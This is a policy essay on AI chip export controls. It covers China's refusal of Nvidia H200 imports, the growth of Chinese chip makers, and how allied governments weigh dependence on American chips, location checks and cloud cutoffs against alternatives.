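This policy is depriving Chinese laboratories of a large amount of computing power that they could have used within months. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong can perform about 1.6 times as many 8-bit operations a second as all the Ascend 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. The sources quoted by TradingPedia did not know whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chip makers, gain leverage in trade talks or keep the H200 out permanently. Letting in small batches for training best fits the aim of protecting Chinese chip makers, since Huawei's chips compete more closely with Nvidia's at running models than at training them.

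The episode weakens the case for the market-share strategy, because American chips cannot keep Chinese developers dependent if Beijing refuses to import them. Supporters of the strategy can reply that American policy led Beijing to refuse. Jordamøn argues that after several reversals in that policy, Chinese planners had good reason to treat any access to American chips as temporary. Eric Xu of Huawei gave a similar explanation in September, saying that the company could not accept a future in which others decided whether to sell chips to China. But Beijing created its first large national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American controls on AI chips, so the reversals probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway.

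### Chinese chip makers' sales

Chinese AI chip companies have grown very quickly under these restrictions. The figures below for Cambricon in 2026 come from IT之家's *寒武纪 2026 年第三季度归母净利润 14.04 亿元，同比增长 147.74%* (2026), and those for Hygon from Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026). Those for two smaller companies, MetaX and Moore Threads, come from Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Where a source gives only the growth rate, the 2025 figure is calculated from it.

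| Company | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (AI chips only) | Full year | $7.5 billion | about $12 billion expected |
| Cambricon | January–September | 4.6 billion yuan | 9.5 billion yuan |
| Hygon | January–September | 9.5 billion yuan | 15.0 billion yuan |
| MetaX | July–September | 0.3 billion yuan | 1.5 billion yuan |
| Moore Threads | July–September | 0.1 billion yuan | 1.6 billion yuan |

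It is hard to tell how much of this growth the restrictions caused, because demand for AI chips has risen everywhere and Hygon also sells ordinary server processors. Cambricon's sales grew much faster before Chinese customs blocked the H200 than afterwards, though they started from only about 0.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2024. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.5 billion yuan, far below the 6.3 billion analysts had expected. Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao (2026), attributes the shortfall to limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of memory. Keeping out more American chips would not have helped Cambricon fill its orders.

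Market shares show the shift more directly, though the sources disagree. The research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei, according to Global Times, which cites Reuters. Xu thinks Huawei's Ascend chips have the larger share but gave no figures, and Huang has said that Nvidia's share fell to zero. IDC's total may include weaker chips and chips that arrived indirectly. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86% of their home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr (2026).

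### Have the controls slowed Chinese laboratories?

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing power. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an update. Both events came before the November rule on remote access, so they are evidence of the effects of the older controls and of Moonshot's popularity.

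The new rule could add considerably to the pressure. The think tank IFP estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, Business Standard reports. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of the total through 2025. Adding the two estimates would be misleading because they cover different dates, but both channels depend on American hardware that Washington is trying to withhold. Bankers are already reconsidering loans for Nvidia chips that the Singaporean company Aolani Cloud planned to rent to ByteDance, according to the Wall Street Journal.

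In an AFP report carried by The Korea Times, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined American measures a "total lockdown" in the short term and "a huge boost" to the determination to switch to Chinese chips. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, told AFP that firms which build applications had felt little effect because few of them train their own models. The measures therefore mainly hurt the laboratories that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

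Those laboratories have kept improving, partly by using less computing power for each task. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that efficiency is much more central to research at Chinese laboratories than at American ones, "largely out of necessity". The Chinese laboratories have also trained models on the outputs of stronger American systems, which reduces the computing power they need. Chan does not think export controls are a cure-all but says "they have bought us some time", according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *In hearing Congress says China stealing American AI models*.

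Feith denies that the controls drive China to develop successful substitutes. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls. These examples show that China can build an industry without controls, but not whether controls affect how quickly it does so. His stronger argument is that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia at the frontier. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission likewise attributes the gap in computing power mainly to American restrictions.

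Controls on chips and controls on chip-making machines affect Huawei differently, which explains much of this evidence. Huawei gains customers because Nvidia's best chips are kept out of China, but it can serve only some of them without the best chip-making machines. Chinese suppliers can therefore take a rapidly growing share of their home market while the country's AI laboratories remain short of computing power.

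### Huawei after the 5G bans

Huawei has lost foreign customers for political reasons before. Starting in 2018, Australia, Britain, Sweden and other countries barred it from their 5G networks. Its annual reports show that revenue outside China fell from about 350 billion yuan in 2019 to just under 250 billion in 2024. Research spending nevertheless rose from 132 billion yuan to 180 billion over the same period. The research firm Dell'Oro estimated Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment at about 30% in both 2020 and 2024.

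Losing a chip supplier hurt Huawei much more than losing foreign customers did. The bans affected the division that sells to telecoms operators, but its revenue fell only 5% between 2019 and 2021, from 297 billion yuan to 282 billion. Chinese operators were building the world's largest 5G network at the time and gave Huawei much of the work. Revenue at the consumer division, which sells phones, halved in a single year, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, after Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand accounts for some of that fall, but the company also could not get enough advanced chips.

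The comparison probably understates what foreign users of AI chips could be worth to Huawei. Phone networks follow common international standards, so Huawei's antennas work in China whether or not anyone in Sweden uses them. AI chips, however, are more useful when other people have written code for them. Without foreign developers, Huawei has to pay its own engineers to write more of that code or rely on Chinese customers to write it.

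### What economists have found about earlier restrictions

American suppliers also lose money from export controls. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. They compared the suppliers' share prices around each announcement with what the wider market would predict, and found losses worth about $130 billion in total. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank loans also fell. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced these customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

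These results support Huang's complaint that controls cost American companies money they could spend on research. They apply less well when Nvidia's chips are scarce, because Nvidia can then sell the capacity to somebody else, just as Huawei loses little from a cancelled order during a shortage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in November 2026 that Washington block chip exports to China that would divert chip manufacturing or AI capacity from the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. Nvidia cannot redirect the capacity it used for the unsold H200s in Hong Kong, because those chips are already made.

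Restrictions can also encourage innovation among the customers they cut off. In a 2025 working paper, Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda studied China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. They used patent, productivity and trade data to compare industries that depend heavily on rare earths with those that do not. After the restrictions, innovation and exports rose in the dependent industries outside China. Foreign manufacturers had found ways to use less rare earth material or use it better, much as Chinese laboratories now economise on computing power.

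Réka Juhász found a longer-lasting effect in a 2018 article on the Napoleonic Wars. The blockade of British trade made British cotton yarn much harder to get in some parts of the French Empire than in others. Regions better protected from British competition built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept an advantage in the industry long after the wars. French spinners, however, could get the machines they needed from workshops in France. Huawei also has a protected home market, but SMIC, which makes its chips, cannot buy the best chipmaking machines.

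China can still buy large amounts of less advanced equipment, and Feith complains that American, Dutch and Japanese companies sell it in enormous volumes. If those machines let SMIC expand as planned, Huawei could eventually have more chips than its Chinese customers want, and losing foreign orders would then cost it money.

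## Does buying from allies replace one dependence with another?

A government that chooses Nvidia over Huawei comes to depend on the United States, which has changed the terms of supply for friendly countries at a few days' notice. A ministry that owns its machines is less exposed, because they keep running if supplies stop, while an American cloud company can end a rented service the same day. Building chips at home, using several vendors or buying from both blocs can each reduce the dependence but not end it.

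### Control of the hubs

Farrell and Newman (2019) study dependence within the networks through which companies move money, data and goods, whereas economists often treat it as a relationship between two countries, such as a buyer and a seller of oil. These networks tend to develop a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can make it hand over information about its users (the "panopticon effect") or cut somebody off (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call the use of either against other countries "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

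A state with a hub on its territory has this power only if its laws and agencies can direct the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could watch users of the messaging system that banks use for payments and cut them off. On the internet, Washington could demand data from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no legal means of cutting off other states.

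The United States can control access to chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The licence requirement creates a chokepoint, and the November 2026 rule adds something like a panopticon by giving the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a way to see data centres' customer records.

| Hub | Home government | Its own use of the hub | American reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design and software | United States | Licences for about 45 countries | Direct |
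| Advanced manufacturing (TSMC) | Taiwan | Put Huawei and SMIC on its control list in 2025 | Foreign direct product rule |
| Advanced lithography (ASML) | Netherlands | Has kept the most advanced machines out of China since 2019 | American parts and technology in the machines |
| High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | South Korea | No comparable ban | Controls of December 2024 |

Four governments have authority over these hubs, but only American controls reach all four. Congress may soon extend that reach through the Match Act, a bill on chip-making equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that American officials would first negotiate with allies over sales to China and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. ASML would need American permission even to service restricted machines that Chinese customers already own. An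 earlier draft of the bill would have banned such servicing.

Other allies have also used their control of key supplies against each other. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. No major factory stopped, but South Korea spent heavily on alternative supplies, and Japan did not lift the restrictions until 2023.

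### What an ally risks

Allied buyers have already seen licensing rules change abruptly. The AI Diffusion Rule put Portugal and Poland in a lower tier than Germany, and BIS dropped the rule before enforcing it. In November 2026 a BIS rule ended Singapore's easier access to chips, although Singapore was an early member of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The same rule also placed conditions on a buyer's customers, and these apply for the life of the chips.

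The pressure can extend beyond hardware. GPPi recounts that Washington restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026 and later lifted the restrictions. GPPi expects any American administration to use access to technology as both reward and threat for as long as American laboratories lead. An administration could, for example, make export licences for chips depend on buying American products at all other layers of the AI stack.

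The dispute does not have to concern technology either. In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed his demand for Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. He did not mention chips, but a government willing to threaten its allies' trade over territory could also threaten their chip supply.

A buyer can also lose support for equipment it obtained lawfully. An American order could stop Nvidia from supplying software fixes, replacement parts or engineers. The Match Act's servicing clause targets China, but it shows that Congress already sees maintenance as something it can withhold.

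### Location checks

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that a program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software can also confirm the identity of Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips cryptographically. The program only reads data, so it cannot turn chips off. Nvidia has given neither a start date nor details of how it will check locations.

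One established method relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

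If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It could be in the Malaysian state of Johor, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The test does not show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting it remotely would go unnoticed.

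The main drawback for an allied government is that Nvidia, and BIS through its audits, would learn where a programme's chips are. A cluster isolated to protect classified files cannot send readings abroad or answer a distant server, so its owner would need another form of proof, such as an on-site inspection.

The Chip Security Act would put checks of this kind into law. Its text has changed several times:

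- A draft of July 2025, U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed on-site audits, certificates from American operators and signals from a trusted server as acceptable methods.
- The August 2025 text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a mechanism for verifying a chip's location before export, starting within a year of enactment.
- In March 2026 a House committee approved a lighter version by 42 votes to 0. It did not oblige companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it let the commerce secretary waive some requirements, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).
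- By July the bill was due to join the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a newsletter reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

In early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. According to Eastland, this version requires either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

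### China's questions to Nvidia

The Chip Security Act drew a response from China's internet regulator within three months of its introduction. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, the chip it had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World (2025)).

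Nvidia denied it the same day, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone remotely access or control them (Fortune, 2025). The company then argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that a built-in switch would give hackers a single weak point to attack and make customers stop trusting American hardware. The post cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

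The regulator published no technical evidence with its summons, and Beijing had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the H20. Nvidia's denial is plausible, because a hidden switch could ruin its business if anyone found it. But Nvidia is vouching for its own product, as Huawei does, and no independent examination of the H20 appears to be public.

The post also distinguished hardware controls from optional software that the customer controls. Fleet Intelligence is software that customers will know about, but it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. A foreign buyer could accept Nvidia's denial and still object to having to use the software.

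### What stops the same day

If Washington ended all dealings with a friendly country's computing programme, the chips in the ministry's own data centre would keep working, because they run without authorisation from Nvidia. Some of the management software sold with them needs a subscription, but researchers can use PyTorch and CUDA without one.

The cluster would then decline slowly. If a share *f* of the chips failed for good each year and the ministry could not replace them, the number left after *t* years would be:

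chips left = original number × (1 − f)^t

With 5,000 chips and 5% failing a year, about 4,290 would remain after three years, or about 3,650 if 10% failed a year. Security flaws that nobody could fix might become a problem sooner than chip failures, at least on a machine open to outside users. The ministry would still have time to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

With rented capacity, it might have no time at all. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after stopping them. The case did not involve AI chips or American sanctions, but a cloud company could stop renting out accelerators in the same way. Owning the data centre would not prevent a cutoff if an American company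 controlled administrator access.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, gives an initial estimate, based on public data, that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. It concludes that Washington could use these operators to regulate chips that have already left the United States, and that other governments cannot assume they control the data centres on their own soil.

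### Three ways to count a country's computing power

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, divide "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, what nationality the companies that own the data centres are, and what nationality the companies that supply the accelerators are. They applied these questions to the data centres of nine public cloud providers, which together hold about 70% of the world market.

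The operation of AI data centres is more concentrated than their location, and the design of their chips is more concentrated still. The New York Times, using the Oxford data in June 2025, reported that 32 countries had specialised AI data centres. American companies ran 87 computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Almost all the chips came from a single designer, Nvidia, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

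The study leaves out government supercomputers and private clusters, so it understates what some countries control. Its questions can still be applied to public programmes:

| System | Territory | Owner | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Britain | British | American |
| IndiaAI Mission's contracted capacity | India | Mostly Indian | American |
| A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia | Malaysia | American | American |
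| Skyvast's server at the 2025 launch | Malaysia | Malaysian | Chinese |

Replacing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's changes only the last column of the table, while much of the European debate concerns the column before it. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (March 2026) asked the EU to reject consortia in which non-European cloud giants hold a dominant position. The forum represents European AI companies that would gain from such a rule, and its letter does not mention who makes the chips. The tender partly meets this request by requiring European control of each project's lead company. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would set four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, with the strictest for sensitive work. The act would protect a ministry from a sudden cut-off by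 an American operator, but not from a change in the export rules for its next order of accelerators.

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to ease these worries. Stanford HAI, a university institute, surveyed offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that such services can increase local control over data and machines but often change the form of the dependence without ending it. A buyer should therefore ask whether local staff could keep the service running if the American company withdrew.

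### Chips designed at home

South Korea has come closest to an alternative. FuriosaAI's RNGD, a chip for running models that TSMC makes with SK Hynix memory, passed a seven-month trial at LG in 2025, and the company received its first 4,000 mass-produced chips in January 2026. The RNGD is far slower than Nvidia's best chips. Rebellions, another Korean company, has announced a stronger chip, the Rebel-Quad, which performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly as many as Nvidia's H200. Samsung makes both the chip and its memory, so this design avoids Taiwan, though Samsung's factories still use American tools. The South Korean government has still kept buying abroad, and in October 2025 it planned to obtain more than 50,000 Nvidia chips for public use.

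Europe has delivered less. The French company SiPearl finished designing its Rhea1 processor in 2025, after years of delays, and relies on TSMC to make it. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, so JUPITER, the German supercomputer due to use it, gets its AI performance from about 24,000 Nvidia chips. DARE, a €240 million EU project, began work on European accelerators in 2025. It includes up to €61.6 million for the Dutch company Axelera to develop a chip for running AI models by about 2028. By comparison, Nvidia spent nearly $13 billion on research in its 2025 financial year.

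In early 2025 India's technology minister spoke of having an Indian AI chip within three to five years. The country's first large foundry, which Tata is building in Gujarat at a planned cost of 910 billion rupees (about $11 billion), is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes, which are far too coarse for a competitive accelerator. TSMC would therefore probably make a competitive Indian AI chip as well.

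A domestic supplier may not stay domestic either. Graphcore was Britain's best-known AI chip company until the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024.

### The other remedies compared

Few researchers recommend complete self-sufficiency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it infeasible for most countries. Brookings (2026) proposes "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependence layer by layer, spreads its purchases and requires software that can move between suppliers.

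| Remedy | Protects against | Leaves | Known cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | Dependence on Nvidia | Foreign factories and American tools | About 2028 for Axelera's chip |
| Several American vendors | One company's shortages or prices | A decision by Washington | Software work for each chip |
| Owned machines | A sudden cut-off | Spare parts and the next purchase | £225 million and about 22 months for Isambard-AI |
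| Chips from both blocs | The loss of either one | American retaliation and Chinese shortages | Months to move a large model |

Buying a computing system costs more at first than renting one, but it can cost less over time. Suppose a system with 1,800 Nvidia B300s costs $216 million, twice the estimated price of the chips alone, and $10 million a year to run. Renting the same number of chips around the clock at $5 per chip per hour would cost about $79 million a year. A ministry that kept its own system busy would therefore recover the purchase price in a little over three years. With light use, renting would be cheaper. S&P Global says that systems run by trusted local operators may also lack the performance and range of services of the largest clouds.

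The value of a second supplier depends on whether the same event could stop both. Let *g* be the chance that Washington halts supplies over five years, and *v* the chance that a particular vendor fails to deliver for its own reasons. A buyer with one American vendor loses its supply with probability g + (1 − g)v. With two American vendors that fail independently, the chance of losing both is g + (1 − g)v². If g is 5% and v is 10%, the risk of losing all supply falls from 14.5% to about 6%, of which 5 percentage points come from the risk that Washington halts supplies.

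Suppose the second vendor is Chinese and has the same 14.5% chance of failing. If the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both suppliers would be about 2%. They are not independent, because BIS treats the use of Huawei's chips as a possible violation. If buying them raised g to 20%, the chance of losing both would be about 4%, still less than with two American vendors. But the chance of losing Nvidia would nearly double, to 28%. That is a poor exchange for a programme that does most of its work on Nvidia chips. The percentages are invented, but a real buyer faces the same choice and has to judge how Washington would react.

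### Are the two dependences alike?

One can argue that dependence on the United States is like dependence on China because a supplier's ability to cut off chips matters more than its present intentions. A data centre ordered in late 2026 will still be running when the next American president takes office in January 2029, and nobody can say what that president will want from allies. The record partly supports this view. The United States has repeatedly used access to AI chips to influence other countries, while China is not known to have withheld AI chips from a foreign government. But China has had few AI chips to withhold, and it has cut off other goods, including Nexperia's simple chips.

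The argument that buying from allies replaces one dependence with another does not help a ministry decide what to buy. The two choices also create unequal dependence. A buyer of Huawei's chips depends on both China and the United States, because it remains exposed to American law and American banks. A buyer of Nvidia's chips depends much less on China, though some parts and raw materials still come from there.

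Those who think depending on the United States is different from depending on China point first to the alliance. The United States has promised to defend most of these allies and would weaken its own side by crippling their research or armed forces. American companies also want the sales, and they lobbied alongside allied governments against the Diffusion Rule. American courts can overrule the president, as the Supreme Court did in February 2026 when it held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise his tariffs. No Chinese court offers a foreign government comparable protection. But Congress has shielded most export-control decisions from judicial review, so American courts are least useful to allies when the dispute is over export controls.

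Allies also have hubs. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman dispute, argue that global networks have several hubs, that dependence tends to run both ways and that imbalances shrink over time. Chips fit this account better than payments do, because Nvidia cannot deliver an accelerator without TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and, usually, Korean memory. A complete break with these allies would therefore hurt the United States badly.

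Such a threat is hard to use in a smaller quarrel. The Dutch government could refuse to license new machines for American factories, but installed machines would keep running and ASML would lose some of its best customers. ASML also gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego, which is subject to American law. Portugal has no hub and would have to rely on the EU to act for it. Even a formal alliance gives limited protection against tighter licensing. Thailand has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1954, and BIS still put it on the November list.
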